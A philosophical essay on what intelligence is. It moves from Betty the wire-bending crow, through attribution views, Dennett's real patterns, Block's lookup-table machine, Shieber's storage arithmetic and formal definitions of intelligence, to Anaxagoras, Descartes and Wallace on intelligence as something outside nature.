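Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik described such a case in *Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (2002). They kept two crows in Oxford, a female called Betty and a male called Abel. They placed a small bucket of food, fitted with a handle, at the bottom of a vertical tube and gave the birds one straight wire and one hooked wire to see which they would choose. On the fifth trial Abel carried off the hooked wire. Betty then bent the straight one into a hook and pulled up the bucket.

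The researchers repeated the test with only straight wire. In nine of ten valid trials, Betty bent the wire and used it to get the food. In the other, Abel got the food with a straight wire. Betty usually tried the straight wire first. She then wedged one end, often in the tape around the base of the tube, and pulled the other end sideways with her bill. She had used hooks that the researchers supplied, but as far as they knew, she had never been trained with bendable material or watched another bird bend any. Many people concluded that she had understood what shape she needed and had invented a way to make it.

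Fourteen years later, *Tool Bending in New Caledonian Crows* (Rutz et al., 2016) described 18 wild crows that were given plant stems while held briefly in aviaries on New Caledonia. Ten of them bent the shafts of the tools they made. Some held the stem underfoot or wedged it, then bent it with the bill, much as Betty had done. So bending is part of the species' ordinary behaviour. Betty had come from the wild as a young bird and might have bent twigs before she came to Oxford.

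Many people thought less of Betty's feat after this. Before then, lecturers and journalists had shown the film of her for years, and she had remained a standard example of insight in animals. If people had praised her only out of surprise, the praise should have faded as the film became familiar, even without new facts. Instead, opinion shifted noticeably when the field evidence arrived. This suggests that the new information changed opinion more than familiarity did, though only roughly, since no one measured opinion year by year and some biologists had doubted the insight story from the start.

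The field study also bore on a question of fact. People had praised Betty partly because they believed she had invented bending, and the study made that less likely. Similarly, when the neighbour hears about the grandmother, he learns that he was wrong about where the farmer's idea came from, and it is reasonable for him to change his mind about the farmer's inventiveness.

Rutz and colleagues found that other crows bend tools, but this does not show what happens in a crow's brain when it bends one, or how Betty produced the behaviour. The wild birds typically curved the shaft of a tool that already had a hook at its tip, while Betty had to turn a straight wire into a hook. An inherited or practised bending routine might explain how she could bend the wire, but not why she did so when she needed a hook.

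Two other studies make the routine look like an incomplete explanation. Weir and Kacelnik reported in 2006 that Betty found a new way to bend aluminium strips, on which her wire technique did not work, and straightened strips when she needed a longer tool. But she also made mistakes that someone who fully understood the task would probably have avoided, such as poking with the wrong end. Bird and Emery reported in 2009 that captive rooks, which are not known to use tools in the wild, also bent wire into hooks.

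Desmond and Haslam fairly criticise people who were too quick to dismiss Betty after hearing about the twigs. Humans ordinarily make hooks too, and that doesn't count against an angler's intelligence. Researchers can test what matters, which is whether the bird adjusts the bending to the problem in front of it.

### Photographing a rainbow

Something can depend on an observer without being made up, as a rainbow does. Two people standing a few metres apart receive light from different drops, so in a sense each sees their own rainbow. But a camera in either place would also record one, and someone who claims to see a rainbow while facing the sun is mistaken. The rainbow depends on where observers stand, not on what they believe. A banknote is different, because it would stop being money if everyone stopped treating it as money.

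Curry's version makes intelligence resemble the rainbow. Once we have settled which problems we care about, it is a matter of fact who solves them well. Surprise, however, depends on what the observer expected. "Surprising" is a bit like "unfamiliar". A town can truly be unfamiliar to a visitor, but the town doesn't change when he gets to know it. If "intelligent" meant only "surprisingly successful", calling the crow intelligent would describe the speaker's expectations as much as the crow.

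The main objection to the attribution view is that people make mistakes about intelligence. Desmond and Haslam rely on this when they say that we are prone to "false positives". A medical test gives a false positive when it indicates a disease that the patient does not have, so there must be a fact about whether the patient has it. But if being intelligent were just a matter of striking someone as intelligent, a slime mould that did so would be intelligent, and nobody could ever be wrong.

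One reply is to specify more carefully whose judgement counts. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, gives a general schema for concepts that depend on our responses: a thing x has property F if and only if observers of kind O judge it to be F in conditions C. Many philosophers think "red" works like this. The schema leaves room for mistakes, since a white shirt under a red lamp looks red but isn't, because those are the wrong conditions.

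It is hard to choose O and C for intelligence. If we choose observers who can tell intelligent things from unintelligent ones, the schema becomes trivial. Wheeler notes that Crispin Wright called such formulations "whatever-it-takes". If we choose average people who know little about the mechanism, as Proudfoot does on Turing's behalf, the schema has content, but then the people who knew least about crows might have been the best judges of Betty. If we choose people who know all the relevant facts, we can still ask what those facts are relevant to.

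Wheeler thinks Turing is better understood through what he calls a reference-fixing model, in which our responses only settle which property the word "intelligence" refers to. Investigators can then discover what that property is, and may find it in things that never impressed us. This makes mistakes easy to explain, but it also brings the attribution view very close to realism.

### Real patterns

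Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) offers a better reply, which keeps a role for the observer and explains how the observer can be wrong. Dennett defines a pattern in terms of compression. Data contain a pattern if someone could describe them more briefly than by listing every item, whether or not anybody has found the shorter description.

He illustrates this with a picture of alternating black and white bars, made of dots, which he printed six times with different amounts of random error. If such a picture has 900 dots, listing them one by one takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. We could instead send the short rule for the bars and a list of the dots that break it. If a fraction p of the dots are wrong, an efficient code for the list needs about 900 × H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

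| Share of dots that break the rule | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 73 |
| 10% | about 422 |
| 25% | about 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

At 1% the bars are clearly there, and at 25% they are still there but harder to see. At 50% the rule saves nothing, so someone who claims to see bars in that picture is wrong, even if the printer started from bars.

We can describe behaviour in the same way. A complete record of the farmer's three weeks would list many thousands of strokes of the spade. "She wants water in the valley and will go around whatever stops it" is far shorter, and it would have led us to expect the loop around the rock. Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for describing something as an agent that does what makes sense given its aims and beliefs. The man who digs wherever the soil is soft also follows a pattern, but that short description fits his digging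 better than one that credits him with good sense. So compression alone isn't enough for intelligence, and the short description must also present the agent as dealing sensibly with its problems.

On this view, calling something intelligent is mistaken when it leads to bad predictions. Someone who expects the squirrel to outwit cars will soon be proved wrong. Betty's admirers expected her to bend material when she needed a hook and to leave it alone or straighten it when she didn't. She mostly did, though her errors belong in the list of exceptions.

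Dennett's account also gives us a reason to keep calling something intelligent after we learn how it works. Turing thought that we lose the temptation to imagine intelligence when we learn a machine's rules. But B, who operates the paper machine and knows its rules, can still avoid a great deal of arithmetic by guessing that it will protect its queen. The rules give him a second way to predict its moves, and guessing still works.

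The observer still has a role, because the same data can contain more than one pattern. Dennett imagines two people who find different patterns in the same data. Each pattern has its own errors, but both people make money by betting on what comes next. He doesn't think there must be a further fact about which pattern is the real one. Curry applies this idea to the uncle and the teacher, who notice different real abilities in the same girl and use the same word for them.

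This seems the most defensible form of the attribution view, but it leaves observers a much smaller role. The patterns exist before anyone notices them, so interpreters choose only which of them to call intelligence. A realist could accept this and still object that the account covers only behaviour. Proudfoot limits Turing's criterion to the actual world partly to exclude an imaginary machine that does well in the imitation game by looking up every reply in an enormous table. The limit does exclude the machine, but anyone who thinks it would be a counterexample already suspects that it matters how a system arrives at its answers.

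## Intelligence as an inner property that behaviour only shows

The idea of a machine that looks up every reply in a table goes back at least to 1956, when Claude Shannon and John McCarthy briefly described one. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block developed it into a full argument that intelligence depends partly on the processing behind behaviour. If Block is right, two systems could respond alike in every situation even if only one of them was intelligent.

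Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all. The farmer's neighbours usually want to know something different, whether one person is cleverer than another.

### A machine that looks up what to say

Block first improves the view he wants to attack. In its crudest form, the view is that anything that passes Turing's imitation game is intelligent. But judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. So Block drops the judge and grants that we can define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence. He also requires only the capacity to reply sensibly, because an intelligent person may be paralysed or playing dumb. The improved view is that conversational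 intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks.

The usual objections to behaviourism don't work well against the view that intelligence is just intelligent behaviour. A good enough actor could groan and limp without being in pain, so pain can't just be pain behaviour. But it is hard to see how anyone could perfectly pretend to be intelligent, since someone who pretends to solve a crossword by filling in all the right answers has solved it.

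Block's machine is meant to seem perfectly intelligent in conversation without being intelligent. People could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list them all and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. They might base the replies on what Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth. It can go on like this for an hour.

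The argument is then:

1. If intelligence were just the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, anything with that capacity would be intelligent.
2. The lookup machine has that capacity, for conversations of up to an hour.
3. The lookup machine is not intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not just that capacity.
5. A person with the same capacity would be intelligent, and the relevant difference is in how the two produce their replies. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

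The argument depends mainly on premise 3. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that if it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. People think the man is a genius until they notice the copying.

Block accepts that engineers could build a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems, and that its intelligence would then be its own. He also thinks that the lookup machine would be just as stupid if its table had come together by a cosmic accident, because its processing is so simple. He admits that he can't say much about what richer processing would consist of. His refutation doesn't require this, since we can reject a definition of life that includes paper clips without having a better one. But realists get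 very little from him about what intelligence is.

### What the machine refutes

Block argues against the claim that some behavioural capacity is enough for intelligence. His argument leaves open whether machines can think, and it doesn't require that everything intelligent work as we do. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them and enjoy their films, and only later discover that their minds run on quite different principles from ours. He says it would be chauvinism to decide that they had never been intelligent. So intelligent beings may not all share a single process, even if some processes rule intelligence out.

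Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it lacks intelligence, so we don't need to consider its processes. But Block designed the machine to match a person's replies, so a critic has to find some other behaviour that shows it isn't intelligent. Block tries to rule this out. If a robot had eyes like a film camera, it could receive only a finite number of picture sequences in a given time, and programmers could in principle list a response to each. The one-hour limit doesn't help the critic much either, because no human could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

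The argument also raises a problem for realists. Suppose a man inherits a book with instructions for every bend, rock and leak that someone could meet while digging a channel. He understands nothing about water, but he looks up each situation and follows the instructions, and his valley becomes as green as the farmer's. Her intelligence could still have made her valley green, just as a match can start a fire even though a magnifying glass can too. But if the book would work just as well, a realist who thinks that intelligence affects what happens to valleys needs to explain why people can't use the book instead.

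### Too many conversations to store

The best explanation is that the book would be too big. Suppose that in a short conversation the judge types 100 words, with ten sensible choices for each word. The machine needs only one reply to each remark, so its own words don't add to the count, but it has to be ready for all 10¹⁰⁰ conversations the judge's choices allow. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if a single atom could store a whole conversation, the machine would need the atoms of 10²⁰ universes.

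Block considers a larger estimate for the full hour. The psychologist George Miller put the number of grammatical twenty-word sentences at about 10³⁰. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Block points out that storing these as a branching tree would avoid a lot of duplication. If the machine kept one reply to each remark, only the judge's fifty sentences would branch, and the total would fall to about 10⁷⁵⁰. He also suggests limiting the test to Basic English, which has 850 words, but that doesn't reduce the number enough either. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* gives 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries for conversations of twenty remarks with ten Basic English words in each, including nonsense.

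The computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this sort of arithmetic to defend the Turing test in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). He grants that Block's machine is logically possible, but calculates how long a conversation it could sustain in our universe. He assumes that the whole accessible universe is available for storage and that every cube of space 10⁻³⁵ metres wide can hold one bit, which is far denser than physics seems to allow. This gives fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits. English carries about five bits of information per word, so each extra word in the test multiplies the size of the table by 32. The table would fill the universe after about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Even if Shieber had underestimated the storage by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the machine would run out of space after about 800 words.

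In later work he took account of the time needed to fetch a reply. A machine can't answer promptly if the answer is stored a billion light years away. The calculations for Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, include these cases:

| Storage available to the machine | Longest test it could pass |
|---|---|
| The whole universe, ignoring the time signals take | 36.6 seconds |
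| A universe ten times older, ignoring the time signals take | 37.2 seconds |
| As much space as signals could cross during the test | about 27 seconds |
| A store the size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| A store one mile in radius, at a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Every row except the last assumes the absurdly dense storage. Once we allow for the time signals take to travel, the limit no longer depends on the size or age of the universe.

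There is a gap between these limits and what a judge observes, since a machine could get through one conversation by having stored just that conversation. Shieber fills the gap with an idea from computer science, the interactive proof, in which repeated questioning makes it extremely unlikely that the subject is bluffing. If 75 of 100 darts thrown at random at a board land on red, probably at least half of the board is red. Similarly, if a subject could handle at most half of all possible lines of questioning, the chance that it would handle three quarters of k randomly chosen ones is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 trials and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

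Real judges don't choose questions at random, though. Many will ask about the weather or request a poem, and programmers can prepare for that. Shieber notes that a judge who adapts her questions to earlier answers may learn more than she would by asking at random. But this helps only if she is trying to expose the machine. Block suggests that a modest number of stored conversations, combined with tricks like Weizenbaum's, might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose track of the conversation in long tests. So an ordinary chat is much weaker evidence than a determined interrogation.

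### Whether it matters that nobody could build one

Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a counterexample can refute such a claim even if it will never occur. If someone defined a bachelor as an unmarried man less than ten feet tall, every actual bachelor would fit the definition, but it would still be wrong, because an eleven-foot man could be unmarried.

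This seems right to me, and Shieber accepts it. Block is less convincing when he adds that the machine might be physically possible if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible. Shieber replies that, according to current physics, a region of space can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely matter divides.

Block reports that Dennett responded to an early version of the paper by amending the definition, so that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. In such an explosion, each added step multiplies the resources needed, as each extra word multiplies the size of the lookup table. The amendment excludes the lookup machine and fits the view of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that the whole task of intelligence is to avoid these explosions.

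Block's main reply is that the amendment concedes his point, since it places a condition on what happens inside the system. He also asks whether the system must avoid the explosion altogether or only put it off for long enough. If it must avoid the explosion, humans may not qualify, because our own methods may also break down on long enough tasks. If delay is enough, a compressed lookup machine with some good tricks might qualify. Finally, he calls the amendment ad hoc. Shieber disagrees, arguing that it amounts to ruling out memorised answers, which are what bothered us about the machine.

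Block's main reply is hard to escape, but it does little damage to Dennett's position. Dennett can accept that intelligence requires a certain kind of processing and still say that we can tell from behaviour whether a system has it. Someone who has talked with a stranger for an hour, on whatever subjects came up, can be confident that the stranger isn't looking up the answers.

This also gives realists the explanation they needed. Nobody could write or carry the book of channels, so someone who can deal with any valley has to work out what to do from much less stored knowledge. So in our world the farmer must have some internal organisation that the man with the book lacks, and she couldn't deal with new valleys without it. Shieber set out to defend a behavioural test, but I think his arithmetic is one of the better arguments for taking a system's internal organisation seriously.

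### Where definitions put intelligence

Many researchers have tried to define intelligence, but their definitions have not settled these disputes. We can sort the definitions by what each implies about the lookup machine.

The best-known mathematical definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. Informally, they take intelligence to be "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is

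Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, meaning anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards. It could be a maze or a game of chess.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose total reward is limited.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
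- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

For example, an environment with a three-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that earns one unit of reward in the first and none in the second gets 0.125 from the pair, while an agent that does the reverse gets less than 0.001.

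Nobody can calculate an agent's score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. The weights also depend on which programming language we use to write the shortest programs. Changing the language changes K by no more than a fixed amount, but if that amount is twenty bits, some weights could change by a factor of about a million. The measure is therefore more useful as a definition of intelligence than as a test. The highest scorer is Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that is also impossible to compute.

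The formula contains nothing about how the agent chooses its actions. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) says the definition "places no restrictions on the internal workings of the agent". Formally, an agent is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history, which makes it a lookup table with infinitely many rows. A thinker and a table that gave the same responses would get the same score. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) classes Legg and Hutter as realists because they rank all systems on a single scale. But their measure is behaviourist in the sense Block rejects, because it depends only on how the agent responds.

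The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that we should measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skill. Suppose two players are equally good at a new board game, but one has played fifty games and the other a million. On Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent, other things being equal, even if they now make the same moves. To compare their intelligence, we have to know what each player started with and how much each has practised, as well as how well they play.

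Behaviour alone wouldn't show that the lookup machine fails this definition. A complete table would include conversations in which the judge teaches Aunt Bertha a card game, and she would appear to pick it up quickly. To see that the machine hasn't learned anything, we would have to know that the replies were already in the table. Chollet takes account of what a system has at the start, so he can exclude the machine, but only if he knows something about what is inside it.

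Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, try to define intelligence using external observation alone. They accept that a lookup table could have perfect skill at a task without any intelligence, and they also require learning, knowledge and reasoning. A system must also plan in good time, since it could eventually find the best plan by trying everything. Timing is a sensible test because an observer can measure it from outside and use it to detect slow searches. But it rules out a lookup table only because real storage is limited, and an ideal table could answer immediately.

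Eric Drexler thinks that people conflate two different properties when they talk about intelligence. In *Why intelligence isn’t a thing*, he observes that we call children intelligent because of what they can learn and adults intelligent because of what they can do. A child may learn quickly but have few skills, while an expert with amnesia who can't form new memories may do brilliant work but learn nothing from it. It would be odd to say that the expert had lost all her intelligence, which is a problem for anyone who equates intelligence with efficient learning. Drexler adds that AI developers typically train a system first and use it afterwards, so learning and doing are easier to separate in machines than in people.

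Drexler calls intelligence a capacity and a property of systems, although his title sounds deflationary. He thinks of it as a resource that people can copy and apply to many tasks, and he denies that it has to belong to a single being with a will of its own.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and they argue that it can't be a mechanism. We identify a mechanism by its parts and how they work together. If intelligence were a mechanism, two people whose brains were organised differently would have different intelligences, but people can have quite different brains and be equally intelligent. Barack and Jaegle argue that describing the mechanism only in outline doesn't solve this problem, because different outlines may fit different intelligent systems, and an outline vague enough to fit all of them may be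 no different from a disposition.

This is a good argument against identifying intelligence with one mechanism. It doesn't weaken Block's claim that some ways of producing behaviour are too simple to count as intelligent, and he uses his Martians to make much the same point about variety. The lookup machine would count as intelligent at conversation on Barack and Jaegle's definition.

They also think that the disposition belongs to a person together with her surroundings. A battery can't light a bulb without a wire and a socket, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to all three together. Similarly, the farmer can't water a valley that has no stream. But the battery has its own disposition to drive a current through whatever wire we attach, and it keeps this disposition when we move it to another circuit. The farmer also takes something with her when she moves to another farm, which is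 probably what most realists mean by intelligence.

### Success without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi also separates intelligence from behaviour, but he applies the distinction to existing systems. In Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, the abstract of one of his lectures, he describes AI as a new kind of agency that solves problems and has serious consequences without any understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. He thinks AI has disproved our old assumption that acting intelligently requires being intelligent.

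If Floridi is right, we can't infer from large effects that intelligence produced them, so we can't simply cite cities and inventions as evidence of what intelligence can do. But Block's machine can't support his view, because Shieber's arithmetic suggests that a system that can discuss almost anything is not working from a complete table of replies. Floridi therefore needs another reason to deny that such a system's processing is rich enough, and he has to explain what understanding or genuine reasoning would add. Without that explanation, his view can look like another case of the AI effect.

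Carrigan (2023), in *The unintelligent agency of generative AI*, quotes Floridi's claim about ChatGPT that "We have liberated agency from intelligence" and objects that the system is not free-standing. Block makes a similar point about the programmers. If people supply the goals, examples and corrections, some of the intelligence behind the system's success may be theirs, though how much will vary between systems. Agency and intelligence may then be less separate than Floridi thinks.

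### What a deflationist can grant

A deflationist can accept Block's conclusion and still deny that intelligence is a thing that produces intelligent acts. If a potter shapes a pot by hand and a factory moulds an identical one, only the first is handmade. The pots differ in how they were made, but handmadeness isn't an ingredient in the clay. Someone who holds the adverbial view can say that "intelligently" works the same way, and that the man who relays chess moves doesn't play intelligently because copying isn't an intelligent way to play.

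This requires a change to Ryle's version of the view. He separated the skilled marksman from the lucky one by asking what else each would do, and the lookup machine would pass any test of that kind. A follower of Ryle has to add that some hidden ways of producing the right responses don't count as intelligent. The addition is small, because it matters only in a case that can't arise, but it means intelligence is not purely a matter of what a system does and would do.

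Other deflationists build flexibility into the definition. Carson Johnston's *Is Generative Artificial Intelligence Intelligent?* (Western University, 2025) defines intelligence as the capacity to carry out functions flexibly and adaptively by interacting with an environment. Johnston calls this definition intentionally deflationary, and suggests that the ability to compute anything computable could then mark the highest degree of intelligence. But the word "capacity" needs care here, because an old home computer with unlimited memory could compute anything computable, but only after somebody wrote the program. If we don't want to credit the computer with the programmer's work, we have to ask what the system itself contributes, as Block did.

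Those who hold the attribution view can concede instead that people developed the word "intelligent" in a world without giant lookup tables, and that we may have to decide whether to extend it to them. Block thinks our concept already excludes the machine, and most people would probably agree at first. But a first reaction to a machine larger than the universe is not very strong evidence about the concept.

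The comparison with pottery fails in one important respect. A handmade pot holds no more water than a moulded one of the same shape, but the farmer can dig in valleys nobody has described to her because of how she works things out. A deflationist who grants this accepts most of the modest realist's position.

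## Intelligence as a power outside nature

People who hold the outside-nature view can accept that the farmer's reasoning turned the valley green, but they think no brain could do that reasoning unaided. The view is old, and some of its defenders knew a great deal about nature, including Alfred Russel Wallace, who co-discovered natural selection.

Arguments for this view usually start from something remarkable that minds do, and that premise is often true. The mistake tends to be inferring from it that natural processes could not have made a mind.

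### A mind that mixes with nothing

Anaxagoras, who was born around 500 BCE, taught that the sun and stars are fiery stones, and the Athenians convicted him of impiety. He thought that the cosmos began as a mixture so thorough that no colour was visible. Then Mind (*nous* in Greek) started the mixture rotating. The rotation began in a small region, and as it spread it separated the dense from the rare and the warm from the cold. In his view, everything still contains a share of everything else, except Mind.

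His reason for the exception is in fragment B12, which *Anaxagoras of Clazomenae* gives in Patricia Curd's translation. Roughly, it runs:

1. Anything that mixes with one thing takes on a share of everything.
2. So if Mind mixed with anything, it would contain a share of everything.
3. Those other ingredients would then thwart it, and it could not control things as it does.
4. But Mind does control things.
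5. So Mind mixes with nothing.

A wooden rudder can steer a wooden ship because of its shape and position, without being made of anything special. This is a reason to doubt Premise 3, although the premise has some appeal, since we don't want a judge to have a stake in the case.

Anaxagoras may not have put Mind outside nature. He calls it "the finest of all things and the purest", which sounds like a description of a very thin material. *Anaxagoras*, an introduction to the fragments, concludes that he imagined Mind as a substance and added a spiritual element to philosophy only in words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that scholars disagree about how to read him.

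Anaxagoras's ancient critics complained instead that he named Mind as a cause but hardly used it in his explanations. In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates recalls being delighted to hear that Mind orders everything. He expected Anaxagoras to explain why it was best for the earth to have its shape and position, but found only air, aether and water. Socrates compares this to saying that he does everything by his mind, then citing his bones and sinews to explain why he is sitting in prison. He needs bones to sit, but he is sitting there because he thinks it right to accept his sentence. Aristotle, who elsewhere praised Anaxagoras as a sober man among babblers, complained in the *Metaphysics* that he brings Mind in like a god in a stage play whenever he can't think of another cause.

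The surviving fragments mostly support this. Anaxagoras explains that water separates from clouds, earth from water, and cold compacts earth into stones, all without mentioning Mind. If we replaced Mind with "the mixture began to rotate", we would lose nothing from his account of stones.

Socrates's example also shows how a mind can explain something. We know what he values, so we can predict that he will refuse if a friend offers to smuggle him out of prison. Anaxagoras never tells us what Mind wanted, so we can't use it to predict anything.

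### An instrument for every occasion

René Descartes had a better argument, because he named particular things that he thought no mechanism could do. In part 5 of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he held that we could not tell a machine with the organs and shape of a monkey from a real monkey, but that we could tell a machine in human shape from a real person. The machine might ask what you wanted if you touched it in one place and cry out if you touched it in another, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest person can. It might also do some things better than we do, as a clock does in measuring time, but it would fail at others.

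Descartes argued that reason is a "universal instrument", useful in every kind of situation, whereas a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each action. In his view, no machine could in practice have enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in life. He concluded that the rational soul cannot come from matter, so God must create it specially.

A machine doesn't need a separate part for every reply, though if it did, Shieber's arithmetic would prove Descartes right. A table of the products of every pair of ten-digit numbers would have about 10²⁰ entries, yet a child who knows the products of single digits and the rules for carrying can multiply any of those pairs. In 1936 Turing described a single machine, with a fixed set of parts, that could carry out any computation that any machine of its type could, given suitable instructions. So having a fixed set of parts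 doesn't limit a machine to a fixed list of tasks.

Language models, which learn by predicting text, can answer what people say to them on almost any subject, which was Descartes's own test. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* describes them as able to take on any task that someone can describe, with varying success. A follower of Descartes could reply that good sense is much harder to mechanise than arithmetic, and it certainly took longer. But Descartes predicted that machines could not produce such answers at all, so it doesn't help his case to add that the machines don't understand them.

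Descartes's view also has a problem that doesn't depend on machines. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him how a soul that takes up no space could push a body. Ryle would have thought the question arises only because Descartes put the mind in the wrong category. People accepted gravity even though it once seemed just as mysterious, and a defender of Descartes can cite that precedent. But Newton could say how strongly two bodies attract each other at any distance, and nobody has a similar law for how souls move hands.

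### More brain than anyone needed

In 1870 Wallace, in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man*, turned from what minds do to how they came about. He had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, and he spent most of the same book defending it. His argument was roughly this:

1. Natural selection gives an animal only as much of an organ as helps it to survive at the time. It cannot prepare for later needs.
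2. Brain size is a good measure of mental power.
3. Prehistoric people, and the living people whom Wallace called savages, have brains almost as large as Europeans do. He put the average sizes for apes, "savages" and "civilized man" in the proportions 10, 26 and 32.
4. The lives of "savages" demand hardly more intelligence than an animal's life does.
5. So these people have more brain than natural selection could have given them.
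6. The extra brain later made mathematics and philosophy possible, so some intelligence must have foreseen the need for it.

Wallace compared this intelligence to a breeder. Someone who understood evolution perfectly but had never heard of farmers might scoff at the idea that anyone had guided the development of the seedless banana or the London dray-horse, and he would be wrong. This comparison is the best part of the essay because it makes hidden guidance reasonable to consider.

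Premise 4 is the worst part of the argument. Wallace claimed that "savages" had no words for abstract ideas and that their singing was mostly howling. These claims come from Victorian rankings of races and are not evidence about anyone's mental needs. In premise 3, Wallace was more generous than many of his contemporaries, since he thought the same people had the capacity for mathematics and needed only the education.

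Before reading the article in which Wallace first aired his doubts, Darwin wrote in *To A. R. Wallace 27 March 1869* that he hoped Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own & my child", meaning their theory. After reading it, he answered in *To A. R. Wallace 14 April 1869* that he differed "grievously" and could see no need for an additional cause. Wallace replied graciously in *From A. R. Wallace 18 April 1869* that a few years earlier he would have found his own opinions equally wild.

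The American philosopher Chauncey Wright gave a fuller answer in *Limits of Natural Selection* (1870). He argued that even the simplest use of language might take more brain power than any other skill, because a speaker has to turn her attention back from an idea to the sign that suggests it. If so, people in every society were already using most of what their brains could do. Darwin made the same point in 1871, credited Wright, and added that even the people whose way of life Wallace thought needed little intelligence had invented traps, canoes and ways to make fire, which take observation, memory and reason.

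Wright also pointed out that an organ useful for one thing can usually do others. Many animals feed by suction, but nobody thinks their mouths developed in anticipation of the pump. Wallace himself had observed that some birds with little natural variety of song learn much better songs from other species in captivity, so by his own reasoning, someone must have given those birds that ability in preparation for captivity.

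Later biologists have proposed further uses for a large brain. Robin Dunbar reported in 1992 that primates with a larger neocortex, relative to the rest of the brain, tend to live in larger groups, perhaps because they have more relationships to keep track of. In 2017, however, DeCasien, Williams and Higham compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. Others think large brains were worth having because they let people learn from one another. Biologists haven't settled which of these uses mattered most, but Wallace's argument works only if a large brain had no use at all.

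Wallace argued separately that if one atom is unconscious, adding a thousand more cannot produce a conscious being, because a whole cannot have what none of its parts has. This principle is false in general, as the clock and its cogs showed. Many philosophers still think that consciousness is a special case, and they may be right. But the difficulty is explaining why digging a channel feels like anything, which gives us no reason to think that a brain couldn't work out where to dig.

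Wallace also thought that the will adds a small force of its own in the brain, because even the most delicate machine needs some force to release its catch. Wright replied that physical forces already account for all the movements of animals. Wallace was right that nobody in 1870 had measured those forces closely enough to confirm this. Since then, physiologists have found that the energy people take in as food closely matches the heat and work they give out. Those measurements could not detect a tiny push inside one nerve, but there is no unexplained movement that requires one.

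### Foresight from hindsight

Wallace's premise 1 is largely correct, as natural selection cannot look ahead. But it can produce things that look as if someone had planned them. For example, a plant's seeds may stay dormant through a warm week in October and sprout in April, as if someone had timed them to avoid the frost. Earlier seeds varied in when they sprouted. The ones that sprouted in October died, and the ones that waited left descendants that also tended to wait. Wright called adaptation "altogether retrospective" because it fits the conditions that ancestors faced. Adaptation works as a forecast only as long as the future resembles the past, which is why the squirrels' habit of freezing fails them in front of a car.

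Selection can also find things that would be too improbable to arise in one step. Suppose a lock has ten dials with ten positions each. There are ten billion combinations, so a thief who has to get every dial right at once probably won't open it in his lifetime. But if each dial clicks when it reaches the right position, he needs at most a hundred tries. Evolution can likewise reach improbable results by keeping partial successes, as long as each step helps its bearer at the time or at least does little harm. The use of an organ can change along the way, as with feathers, which probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped birds to fly. Critics of evolution often object that half an organ is useless, which would be a serious problem if organs always had the same use.

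In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett described the disagreement in terms of skyhooks and cranes. A skyhook is an imaginary hook that hangs from the sky and lifts things with no support below. It represents a mind or power that does design work without having come from simpler, mindless processes. A crane also lifts things, but it stands on the ground, and smaller cranes may have helped to build it. It represents a product of natural selection that speeds up later design work. Dennett's examples of cranes include sex, which combines useful genes from different parents, and culture, which lets people pass on an idea without waiting for a gene.

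Intelligence could be a very powerful crane. Antikythera similarly describes the history of life as a short series of transitions in which smaller things combine into larger ones that store and pass on information in new ways. Human language comes late in the series, followed by AI.

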